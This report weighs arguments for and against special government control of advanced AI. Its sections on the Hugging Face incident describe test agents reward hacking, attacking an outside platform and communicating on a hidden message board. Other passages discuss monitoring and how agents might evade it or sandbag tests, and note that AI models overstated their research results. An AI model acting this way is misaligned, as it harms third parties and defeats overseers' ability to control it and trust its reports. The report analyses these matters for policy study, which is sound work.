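# Does Advanced AI Warrant Special Control? The Arguments For and Against

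## What counts as special control, and what the two sides disagree about

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does tasks for which people use their intelligence, such as translating, programming or reading an X-ray. Many existing laws already apply to it. Medical devices need regulatory approval whether or not they use AI, and fraud is illegal whether or not it involves a chatbot. Governments and companies disagree about whether the most advanced AI also needs special control, meaning restrictions on building, releasing or using AI that go beyond the law for ordinary products, such as requiring a licence to release a system or ordering a developer to stop work on one.

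Supporters of special control think that advanced AI could cause harm too large or too sudden for ordinary law to handle. Their opponents hold some version of the "nothing new" position, that AI's risks resemble those of earlier technologies and need no special control. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, traces the most urgent disputes over AI policy to a disagreement about whether AI is "normal". Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue that it is in their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, which puts AI in the same class as electricity and the internet. The other side expects recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces more capable AI, to end in superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual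 work. "Normal" covers several separate claims, though, and a person can accept some and reject others.

### The models and the dangers in dispute

An AI model is a program that has learned from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote out. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how the model responds. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. Since the frontier moves, a law about frontier models has to set a threshold somewhere. The White House's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, bases its threshold on hacking ability. Agencies run classified tests of a model's cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides whether the model counts as a "covered frontier model". A model with dangerous knowledge of biology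 but mediocre hacking ability could fall outside that definition.

People can use a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's ChatGPT, only through its developer's service. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and change it. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) gives Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen as examples. Developers of open-source models also disclose information about the training data and the code that turned the data into weights, so an article from Brookings places these models at the far end of a spectrum of openness. Most of the policy dispute concerns only the weights.

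Publishing a model's weights matters for control because it limits what the developer can do after release. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that a developer who publishes weights can no longer revoke access, update the safeguards or prevent misuse. The developer of a closed model can still do all three, at least in principle. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) agree that nobody can recall published weights and that users can remove their safeguards more easily. They add that open-weight models greatly benefit research and commerce, particularly for people with few resources.

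The debate is mostly about two dangers, misuse and loss of control. Misuse is a person deliberately using AI to cause harm, for example by breaking into a hospital's computers or planning a biological attack. Loss of control means AI systems acting against their operators' intentions in ways the operators fail to prevent or stop, and it can happen without anyone intending harm. Bengio and colleagues use the phrase more narrowly, for scenarios in which systems run outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. Because these definitions differ, people who agree on the facts can still disagree about whether loss of control has already happened.

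The two dangers call for different controls. Limiting a model's release keeps it from would-be attackers but does little about a system that its developer runs internally. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that developers now use AI to automate major parts of their internal safety work and oversight. Its research priorities include ways for outside authorities to learn of such uses once they cross a regulatory threshold.

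Both sides generally agree that AI is a general-purpose technology, used across most of the economy. This makes it awkward to control. The ability to write working software is useful to both accountants and thieves, so restricting a model affects both. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer that regulators focus on particular uses of AI and leave its development alone, with some exceptions such as transparency rules. Most proposals for special control instead apply to the model itself, before anyone knows what its users will do with it.

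### From disclosure to a halt

Disclosure duties are the mildest special control. A developer must tell the government or the public what it knows about a model's dangers, but may then go ahead. A June 2026 House bill would require developers of frontier models to report dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026).

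Testing before release is more demanding, because the developer waits while outsiders examine the model. The June executive order sets up a voluntary form of it, in which developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The same section states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. In a July 2026 statement of Anthropic's position, Amodei calls for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Such testing amounts to a disclosure duty if the government can only publish a bad result, but it is effectively a licensing requirement if the government can also forbid the release.

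Export limits on chips act earlier in the supply chain, on the specialised processors that developers need to train and run large models. A government stops its companies from selling the best chips to certain countries. This does not restrict what domestic developers build, but it burdens foreign developers and the chipmakers that lose sales. Such limits can slow a foreign laboratory's next model, but they cannot restrict access to weights that someone has already published. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) concludes that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

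Under a licensing system, nobody may build, release or distribute a model above the threshold without permission. Senate negotiators in September 2026 were drafting something close to this, a bill that would let the government block certain models it judges unsafe, with a right of appeal to a federal court, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). A veto differs from a licence because release is lawful until the government objects, but a company planning a launch may not notice much difference. Another bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). That power works on a closed model but would do much less about an open-weight model with copies on thousands of private machines.

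A ban on publishing weights stops developers from releasing any model that way, whatever its merits. It also raises a constitutional problem in the United States. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, finds it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing regime for them should include free-speech protections either way. Governments can also achieve part of a ban's effect indirectly. SiliconANGLE reports that the US Department of Commerce considered putting several Chinese AI laboratories on a trade blacklist in 2025, which would have barred American companies from using their models without a licence.

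The strictest measure is a halt to development, under which nobody trains a more capable model for a fixed period or until some condition is met. Every other measure lets developers build at least some frontier models. A halt is also the only measure that reliably addresses dangers arising before release, which is why people who worry mainly about loss of control tend to raise it.

This order of severity is rough. A licence that officials grant within a week could burden a company less than a compulsory test lasting six months, and a chip embargo may seem much harsher in Shanghai than in California.

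### Three marks of an extraordinary intervention

Kapoor and Narayanan offer a second way to measure severity. In a 2026 reply to Thompson for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they define "extraordinary" government intervention by three criteria meant to apply to any powerful technology.

An extraordinary intervention tends to be precautionary, restricting an activity because of anticipated harm before anyone has shown that the harm occurs. It also tends to limit the liberty of people who are not directly responsible for the harm. When a government forbids a release to stop terrorists, for example, it also restricts the company and its law-abiding customers. Finally, it tends to bypass the normal processes of government, relying on emergency declarations or executive orders instead of legislative debate and a vote. An intervention need not have all three features, but Kapoor and Narayanan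 demand a stronger justification the more of them it has. They also consider a precautionary measure more extraordinary when a less restrictive one could deal with the same risk.

A measure's place on the scale from disclosure to a halt does not determine which of the marks it has. A licensing law that Congress passed after long hearings would have the first two marks but not the third. The June executive order bypassed the legislature, but it requires nothing of developers, and Kapoor and Narayanan place voluntary testing before release low on their scale. They also consider chip export controls modest, because countries routinely restrict exports of sensitive goods.

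The first two marks are not peculiar to AI either. Medical regulators make every manufacturer prove a device safe before anyone has come to harm from it, and few people find that unusual. A licence for frontier models would be unusual because it would cover a tool with millions of uses rather than a product with one. The marks are best read as a way of setting the burden of proof. They do not settle whether a given control is justified, and Kapoor and Narayanan themselves say that precaution is sometimes warranted.

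### The case for special control in four premises

Supporters of special control rarely set out their reasoning in full. Most versions of it need something like the following.

1. Advanced AI can cause harm too large or too fast for ordinary remedies, such as lawsuits, insurance and rules written after an accident.
2. AI adds to what people could already do without it.
3. Controls can prevent the harm, or delay it for long enough to matter.
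4. Controls do so at an acceptable cost, compared with the alternatives.

Therefore governments should adopt the controls.

Premise 2 concerns marginal risk, the risk that a technology adds to what people could already do without it. If an attacker could do just as much damage using a search engine and library books, taking away the model would not make anyone safer. The premise is easy to grant for loss of control, since without AI there would be no system to lose control of, but for misuse, researchers have to measure how much risk AI adds.

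Rejecting any one premise is enough to reject the conclusion, and the main arguments against special control are against different premises. Two of them concern premise 1. Some critics argue that if the use of AI spreads through society as slowly as electricity did, its effects will arrive over decades, and courts and regulators will have time to respond. Others say that AI companies, activists and journalists exaggerate the danger, and that the harm is unlikely or much smaller than they claim.

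Critics who point out that the dangerous information is already public are disputing premise 2. They can accept that a biological attack would be a catastrophe and still deny that AI makes one more likely. People who think powerful AI will inevitably spread reject premise 3. They believe that the techniques are widely known and some developer will use them, so a control can at most change who builds it first.

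Premise 4 has two sets of opponents. One holds that wide access to AI is good in itself and that controls would sacrifice it. For example, an open letter on the website of Microsoft (2026) presents open-weight models as a way to widen access, encourage competition and give Americans more control over the technology they rely on. Nvidia, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies signed the industry's appeal against restrictions, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). The other set prefers resilience, a society's capacity to withstand, limit and recover from harm, whatever its source. They may accept that AI is dangerous, and even that controls would help somewhat, but they expect governments to improve safety more by putting the same effort into securing hospitals and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

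The offence-defence balance, which is whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more, affects two premises. If AI helps defenders more, the harm in premise 1 is smaller and the downside of restriction in premise 4 is larger, because a restriction takes tools away from the people guarding the networks.

The "nothing new" position therefore combines several independent claims, and evidence against one does not necessarily count against the others. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI will affect jobs slowly because it takes time to diffuse. They do not use this argument for misuse because, they note, an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt anything. They rely instead on the offence-defence balance and on resilience. Thompson agrees with them about jobs so far but disagrees about the dangers, which is consistent because the claims are separate.

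Some claims are also hard to reconcile. A critic might say that chatbots give a would-be poisoner nothing beyond what is on the internet, and also that they put expert knowledge within everyone's reach. The critic then needs to explain how both can be true. One possible explanation is that making a poison takes laboratory skill, while drafting a contract takes mostly knowledge.

Supporters, by contrast, need all four premises to hold for the same harm and the same control. They can easily slip between cases, using a story about superintelligence to show the scale of the danger, a study of novices in a laboratory to show the added risk, and the example of chip exports to show that control is feasible. Each point might be correct without all three supporting the same control. How strong each premise must be also depends on the control. A duty to report test results is a light burden, so a modest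 danger could justify it. A halt to development would sacrifice so much that its advocates need a very strong version of premise 1.

The "too big to ignore" position holds that the possible harm is so large that it justifies action even when its probability is uncertain. Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity, and people who take this position let severity make up for doubt about probability. On their view, supporting premise 1 requires showing only that nobody can responsibly dismiss the possibility of a catastrophe, not that one will happen or is even likely.

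Bengio and colleagues call the difficulty behind this an "evidence dilemma": governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Kapoor and Narayanan's first mark is a reason to raise the standard of proof, and the size of the stakes is a reason to lower it. But even if the standard for premise 1 is very low, a supporter who appeals to the stakes must still establish the other three premises. That includes showing that the proposed control would reduce the harm and that a less burdensome measure would not work as well.

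## The argument that advanced AI is a new kind of risk

Supporters of special control usually defend premise 1, that ordinary remedies are inadequate for advanced AI, by arguing that AI differs in kind from anything courts and regulators have handled before. Every technology is new at first, so novelty matters only where it removes something that ordinary regulation depends on. A regulator generally needs to know what a product is for and what it can do, find the units already in use, hold somebody responsible for them, and have time to learn from the first accidents. Supporters claim that AI undermines all of this because it is general, developers discover its abilities late, copies cost almost nothing, it pursues goals by itself, and it may speed up its own development.

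A person can accept all of those claims and still oppose controls. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor on the forum LessWrong, says their view that AI is merely a new tool is deeply wrong, but allows that their policy conclusions may be correct. It argues that if AI really is abnormal, the United States has even more reason not to slow its defensive work while its adversaries speed up their offensive work.

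### Generality and late discoveries

Medical regulators approve a device for a stated purpose. When a hospital buys a program that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, managers hold meetings, sign a contract and train the staff, and at each step someone can ask whether the program is safe. Doctors can start using a general chatbot without any of these steps. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts rapid AI progress, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The reply cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and observes that this use has mostly bypassed institutions. A doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan for red flags is using a general product as a medical one, and device regulators don't see that use.

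Generality is a weaker argument than it looks, though. Electricity is just as general, and governments manage it largely by regulating wiring and appliances. A doctor who harms a patient by following a chatbot's advice is also still liable for malpractice. Rules about particular uses, which Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, therefore work on people with a licence, a reputation or a job to lose, but attackers ignore them. Against attackers, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on downstream defences, such as filters that catch fraudulent emails whether a person or an AI wrote them.

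Developers also test a trained model to find out what it can do, because they choose its data, size and training method, not its abilities directly. In a book excerpt in Fortune (2026), the writer Robert Wright recalls assuming in 1983, like most people in AI, that someone would have to deliberately build the connection between words and their meanings into a machine. Today's language models learn to use words skilfully although they start training with nothing like a dictionary. Ruby (2026), in *AI is a technology like wheat and horses*, contrasts AI with a car, whose designer understands the reason for every part. People shaped wheat and horses to suit their needs without designing them part by part.

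Any system of approval before sale can miss abilities that surface only after training, because testers can test only for the abilities they think of. Testing a sample of abilities does not help much either because, as The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* points out, one skill often predicts similar skills in humans but not in AI. A model that fails an easy chemistry question may still answer a hard one. This unevenness is also a reason not to infer general brilliance from one brilliant result, so it weakens some alarming extrapolations as well as some comforting ones.

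Medicine offers a partial precedent. Doctors discover some of a drug's side effects only after its approval. Regulators respond by collecting reports and, if necessary, withdrawing the drug, which assumes that it can be withdrawn.

### Cheap copies and autonomous agents

A carmaker can trace and recall faulty cars, but nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published, and even a closed model is a file that someone could steal. Easy copying is not new to software, however. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) describes the Morris worm, a self-replicating program that a Cornell graduate student released in 1988 to measure the size of the internet. Within hours it had spread to some 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the network. The United States responded by founding an emergency response team at Carnegie Mellon University,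 and did not require programmers to hold licences.

AI lets people copy the ability to do skilled work, whereas the worm only repeated one task. An owner with enough chips can run hundreds of competent AI workers at once, while a criminal gang once had to recruit each hacker and trust them to keep quiet. Dean Ball of OpenAI, whom the foundation quotes, worries about malicious actors deliberately deploying swarms of such agents. Easy copying therefore mainly multiplies the risk from the ability being copied, and adds none if that ability is harmless.

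An AI agent is a model that carries out a long series of actions towards a goal without a person approving each one. Ordinary law depends on finding a person who intended the harm or failed to take care, and an agent seems to separate that person from the harm. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks the existing vocabulary fits agents badly. In *Control. Ownership. Perspective*, he calls "rogue" inaccurate and "autonomous" not quite right because the agent is only trying to complete a task that people set, even though it takes steps they really do not want.

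Martin nevertheless thinks the law can start from the rule that whoever owns the agent answers for it. He takes the idea from Jack Watling, a military analyst, who argues that a commander bears the same responsibility for killing civilians in a building whether he bombs it or sends in robots. Western governments applied much the same rule to two cyberattacks in 2017, blaming North Korea for one and Russia for the other, although both attacks probably spread far beyond what either state had intended. The comparison with horses also supports Martin, since owners have long had to pay for damage done by animals whose minds nobody designed.

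Ownership determines who pays for the harm but does less to prevent it. Liability deters a company only from harms it can foresee, and only up to the amount it could lose, so it works better for a network break-in than for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth. Autonomy therefore gives little support to premise 1 unless the agents are also capable of very large harm.

### The feedback loop in AI research

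The argument from recursive self-improvement is that AI could advance faster than courts and regulators can respond. A developer uses its current model to write code, design experiments and analyse the results. This speeds up research, so the next model arrives sooner and is better at research, and the developer uses it to build its successor. Courts and regulators learn case by case, over years. They could not keep up if this loop produced a far more capable model every few months, and the progress would happen inside the laboratory, before there was a product on sale for anyone to inspect.

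Thompson contrasts AI with cars, which changed the world but did not improve themselves. He reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has estimated a 60% chance that AI will reach the self-improvement threshold by 2028. In an essay from around mid-2025, the AI Futures Project expected the self-improvement loop to start within two to ten years.

A feedback loop can also weaken, depending on how much each gain in ability speeds up the search for the next. A toy equation illustrates this. Let A be AI's ability to do research, starting at 1 and growing at the rate dA/dt = kA^φ. Here k sets the initial pace, and φ measures how strongly ability feeds back into growth, after allowing for new ideas becoming harder to find. Set k to 1 per year. After six months, A reaches 1.56 if φ is 0.5, 1.65 if φ is 1 (ordinary exponential growth) and 1.78 if φ is 1.5. An observer could hardly tell the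 three apart at that point, but after 23 months A is 3.8, 6.8 and 576 respectively.

The steepest of these curves goes to infinity one month later, which no physical process does. Shortages of chips or electricity, or the time experiments take, would flatten it at some unknown point. But none of the three curves jumps during those 23 months.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that the automation of AI research will increase gradually, with no single moment at which self-improvement arrives. The AI Futures Project agrees that there will be no discontinuity but does not find this reassuring. It points out that two points a millimetre apart on the face of Mount Everest are at almost the same height, yet nobody would want to ski down it. Change without sudden jumps can still be large between one session of the legislature and the next, which is what matters to a regulator.

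Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about bottlenecks is better. AI researchers tend to crowd around popular ideas, as they did when they neglected neural networks for decades. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a study by Johan Chu and James Evans of more than a billion citations in 241 subjects, which found that new ideas break through less easily in fields that publish more papers. If so, AI systems could produce a lot of research without much progress, and φ would be low. The AI Futures Project grants that conformity might one day slow AI research, but sees no sign that it has.

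### How far AI has automated AI research

Anthropic published the most direct evidence in September 2026. According to Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026), the company's model Claude "led" about 26% of its AI research and development work in August. The share was under 1% in February. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the index behind this figure as one of three measurements that would let the public follow what happens inside AI companies. The other two cover how agents are overseen and how computing power is divided.

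IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic calculated that Claude leads 26% of its internal AI research and development. Staff drew about 15,000 tasks from work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026 and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories. Claude then studied how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude evaluator rated the degree of automation on a scale devised by Epoch AI, a research group. "Leading" means roughly that the AI does most of a task from high-level instructions while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the measured work but did none of it fully autonomously.

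Anthropic's own model rated how much of the company's work that model does. Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators verify such figures. The index could also have risen steeply even if the underlying ability improved smoothly, because it has a threshold and many tasks may have crossed from "collaborating" to "leading" at about the same time.

A 26% share also does not imply a large gain in speed. If it were a share of working time and Claude did that part instantly, research would go only 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast, because the remaining 74% would take as long as before. The true figure could be higher, since Claude also helps with most of the rest, or lower, since supervision takes time. Much of the dispute concerns the parts of research that people still do because even one slow human step would limit the speed of the whole loop.

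*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes carrying a research project from start to finish as an obvious gap in AI's abilities. AI can already do software engineering for AI research, create datasets and improve a system against a defined measure. A model that does these tasks well shortens the work around each experiment, but people still have to think of the methods worth trying.

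In October 2026 Owen and Bye reported early results from Epoch AI's test of whether models can invent a new training technique unaided. The researchers chose a method that people had recently developed, in which an AI teaches itself from its previous mistakes, and gave the underlying problem to models that had never seen the paper describing the method. The models' best attempts achieved 15% of the human method's gain, despite experiments costing thousands of dollars. The models' write-ups also overstated their findings.

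Epoch AI used a single invention as its benchmark, which is weak evidence of a general limit. How much its result counts against the loop depends on where progress in AI comes from. If most of it comes from thousands of modest improvements, models that run experiments well could drive the loop without inventing anything remarkable. If it comes from occasional new methods, the most important step still depends on people. The overstated write-ups are a problem in either case, because a laboratory that relies on automated researchers must be able to trust their reports.

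AI has also had partial success at ordinary research work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models some of their group's regular tasks, including planning research projects, and graded them by the standards the group applies to staff. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. When their colleague Anson Ho had earlier tried to automate his own job, AI failed every task. A later round tested six models, including newer ones, and Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the group's standard for an employee.

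In November, METR, a research institute that evaluates AI models, reviewed the abilities relevant to AI research. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that these abilities are also becoming harder to measure. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to wait for clear evidence, because the three curves in the toy equation separate late, and only better measurement would show early which one applies.

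### The Hugging Face incident

Arguments about autonomous agents were largely hypothetical until July 2026. That month, agents that OpenAI was testing reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, whose platform serves more than 18 million developers. The agents were apparently trying to find out how the test would grade them. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), METR's investigation found that about 700 agents took part over six days, and that about 1,200 had exchanged messages and files on an unauthorised message board. OpenAI and two independent research firms published their findings on August 26 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed similar episodes in their own tests.

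Whether this incident was a loss of control depends on the definition. It fits the broad sense, since the operators failed to stop the agents in time, but not the narrower sense that Bengio and colleagues use, because OpenAI eventually shut the models down. The dispute over the incident supports the complaint by Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) that even writers who discuss loss of control at length do not first establish what control is.

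OpenAI came to describe the incident as a failure of alignment. Its *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first saw mainly a security issue and later concluded that its models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discusses reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by a route its designers did not intend, and difficult tasks that gave the agents no safe exit. On this account, nobody instructed the agents to attack anyone, but training had rewarded success and the agents looked for any way to achieve it.

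Many people in AI safety think OpenAI has still not grasped how serious this is. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, objects that the company treats the problem as mostly ordinary. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate what "motives" drove the worst ones. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has documented dozens more cases across all the major AI companies. This is the best evidence for the view that this is an alignment problem, since one company's bad habits would not explain similar behavior in its competitors' models.

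*The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (Archer, 2026), written with Nobel Suhendra, rejects the reading on philosophical grounds. Archer and Suhendra argue that a truly general intelligence would step back from an absurd plan and question the command, so agents that carry on anyway are showing the limits of their generality. This may well describe the agents correctly, but that limitation does little to reduce the danger. A system that can break into a company but cannot ask itself whether it should is not obviously safer than one that can do both. Archer and Suhendra accept that such systems still pose risks.

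Cybersecurity specialists mostly saw the incidents as negligence. Martin notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute all ran their tests without full live monitoring of the agents, and that it was unclear whether anyone watching could have stopped them. The institute promised that all future tests would have live monitoring and a way to switch the agent off. Martin calls this fix surprisingly easy and the real harm from the incidents negligible. He wrote soon after the institute's disclosure, when less was known about OpenAI's case.

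In *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) count roughly nine weeks between the first warning signs and the shutdown, and note that OpenAI resumed the tests after a serious alert, only days before the attack. They see no evidence that the agents were impossible to control. They also argue that talk of misalignment helps the company, because an inquiry that begins with the model's behaviour makes the managers' decisions look like bad luck. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, cites a *New York Times* report that two employees had told executives months before the attack that the company was not monitoring its models properly during tests. According to the report, the executives replied that testing had to proceed quickly for the models to come out on time. A Senate subcommittee,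 the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general have already opened inquiries under existing law.

The Foundation for American Innovation calls the incident a "normal accident", a term that the sociologist Charles Perrow introduced in 1984. Writing after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, Perrow argued that even flawless management could not prevent occasional failures in complex systems, though people sometimes use the phrase to mean ordinary carelessness. If his argument applies to AI laboratories, live monitoring and an off switch would reduce the number of incidents but not eliminate them. Perrow also raised the possibility of abandoning technologies of this kind, which would put him closer to the supporters of a halt than to the "nothing new" position.

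The foundation acknowledges this and draws another lesson. Society can decide that living with accidents is better than redesigning the technology from the ground up, and can use small accidents to prepare for large ones, as it did after the Morris worm. But the foundation says that building the network of response teams took until about 2005, and it doubts that society will have nearly as much time with AI.

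Much of this dispute is about two different questions. Misalignment would explain why the agents attacked Hugging Face, and negligence explains why nobody stopped them for so long. Both can be true, and misalignment would not excuse the negligence. But the two explanations have different policy implications. If basic precautions would have been enough, liability and security standards may deal with the problem. If agents will keep looking for forbidden routes, and get better at finding them, those precautions will have to improve as quickly as the agents do.

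### Kapoor and Narayanan's revised view

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, try to combine the two readings. They consider the incidents mainly a matter of security, and they agree with the security specialists that OpenAI's precautions were inadequate and that known methods would have prevented the attack. But they do not think that applying thirty-year-old security practice is enough. They consider restraining one's own agents an unsolved problem that will stay manageable only if companies and governments invest in it.

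Their proposals include making AI companies liable for what their agents do, doing more research on restraining agents, turning existing research into usable tools, and setting standards for how AI companies organise themselves. They attribute to the AI safety community the assumption that a rogue agent is inherently catastrophic because an endless list of dangers follows from it. They reject this assumption and prefer to identify particular dangers and defend against each. One urgent danger is hacking, which agents can carry out without human help.

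The essay is unusual in this debate for listing its authors' mistakes. Kapoor and Narayanan write that they paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies develop and test models, before deploying them widely, and that they were too confident companies would take basic precautions. They also underplayed how uneven AI's abilities are, and so underestimated how fast it could improve in particular fields such as cybersecurity.

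Their mistake about development matters most for the dispute over special control. *AI as Normal Technology* located both the benefits and the risks of AI primarily in deployment, and concluded that the speed of progress in AI methods was not directly relevant to AI's impact. That reasoning supported regulating uses and leaving development largely alone, but an attack launched from inside a developer's own tests involves no deployment to regulate. Kapoor and Narayanan's new emphasis on standards inside companies follows from the correction. It moves them some way towards people who want outside authority over development, although they stop well short of licensing. The admission about precautions has a similar effect, because companies neglecting cheap and familiar safeguards under commercial pressure would be a reason for compulsory standards even if AI is a normal technology.

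Proponents of the "continuity hypothesis" maintain that it has held up. Agents' misbehaviour became notorious while they were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding it, and the public reacted fiercely. Society therefore got its warning in time, which someone expecting a sudden catastrophe would not have predicted.

This is fair, but part of the evidence is biased. People can only study the agents they catch, so the known cases will always over-represent agents that hide badly. Even these cases went on for weeks, and according to Nguyen and colleagues' chronology, OpenAI confirmed its models' involvement only after Hugging Face had announced the breach. The continuity hypothesis also requires people to act on warnings, such as the one OpenAI's staff had in May.

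### Whether oversight is enough without alignment

Researchers use "AI control" to mean measures that keep agents from doing harm whatever the agents are disposed to do, such as monitoring, restricted access and off switches. This report calls these measures "oversight" to avoid confusion with special control. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that an extra dollar now does more good when spent on oversight than on alignment. They gave a more general reason in *AI as Normal Technology*, which is that a model needs to know a great deal about the user and the situation to judge for itself whether a request is harmful. Giving it that information breaks the security principle that every program should have only the access it needs, and exposes the information to theft.

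The AI Futures Project also values oversight as a way to gain time while AI is close to human ability, but does not expect it to work once AI is much more capable. Its argument borrows a joke by the computer scientist James Mickens, who divides attackers into Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, and everyone else. A good password is enough unless the attacker is Mossad, in which case nothing is. Ordinary security assumes that people can tell their friends from their enemies, that attackers have limited resources, and that no attacker can overturn the legal order that protects the victim. A hostile superintelligence, if such a thing is possible, would violate all three assumptions. Intelligence agencies have excellent computer security and still worry about whether their own employees are spies, and the AI Futures Project thinks AI developers will need to worry about their models in the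 same way.

The comparison supports alignment less clearly than the AI Futures Project supposes. Intelligence agencies rely on both loyalty and oversight because each can fail. They cannot read their employees' minds, so they restrict what each person may see and check what each person does, and even then they miss some traitors. The agents of 2026, who hid their message board poorly, were also much less skilled at concealment than Mossad.

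Anthropic already monitors its agents both as they act and afterwards. It analysed more than a billion of their decisions in August 2026, and its live monitoring system blocked about one in 47,000, IT之家 reports. A second system reviews past actions and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks. People look at roughly 50 of these. A low rate of blocked actions could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses things.

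People cannot do most of the monitoring at that volume, so developers have begun to automate oversight with AI. Oversight then depends partly on alignment, because a company that uses one model to monitor another needs some reason to trust the monitor, even if a narrow monitor is easier to trust than an agent with wide powers. Alignment also depends on oversight, because developers can confirm that a model is aligned only by observing and testing it.

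The remaining disagreement is about how far agents will outpace the people and programs that monitor them. Kapoor and Narayanan are cautiously optimistic that oversight can keep up, given the investment. The AI Futures Project expects agents to outpace it through recursive self-improvement. Developers could test part of this now by having agents attempt forbidden actions and measuring how many the monitors catch as the agents improve. If the catch rate held steady across model generations, that would support Kapoor and Narayanan. If it fell, the case for limiting the models themselves would be stronger. Such tests would be less informative about an agent that could recognise them and deliberately fail.

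## The argument that AI will spread slowly, as electricity did

Even if a feedback loop in AI research produced very capable models within a few years, daily life could still change slowly. Hospitals, banks and factories would have to find uses for the models, learn to trust them and reorganise around them, which takes a long time however good the models are. The diffusion argument against premise 1 is that this delay will give courts and regulators time to respond.

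Narayanan and Kapoor make this argument most fully in an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They expect AI capabilities to keep increasing indefinitely, and think their argument would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast. They present slow diffusion as the median outcome but don't give it a probability.

### Four stages with separate speed limits

Narayanan and Kapoor divide AI's path from research to widespread use into four stages. Invention produces new AI methods, such as large language models. Product development, which they call innovation, turns a method into something people can use. Adoption occurs when a person, team or company decides to use it. Diffusion is the wider social process through which adoption grows, and it may require companies to restructure and legislatures to change the law.

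The argument depends least on the limits on invention, such as the cost of computing power. Product development is slower because developers have to learn from real-world use. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human within hours by playing against itself, and losing those games did no harm. Self-driving cars also improved through a feedback loop, in which a better car could drive in more realistic conditions and collect better data for the next version. That loop took more than two decades because the need for safety limited how far companies could scale up each round.

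Narayanan and Kapoor call the general problem a "capability-reliability gap". An agent that usually books the right flight may impress in a demonstration but is too unreliable to be a good travel agent. Organisations also depend on tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down, so developers may have to learn it afresh in each industry and sometimes in each company. Much of this difficulty doesn't show up in test scores. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of candidates on the American bar exam, but the exam rewards recalling legal knowledge, and lawyers spend much of their time on work that is harder to grade.

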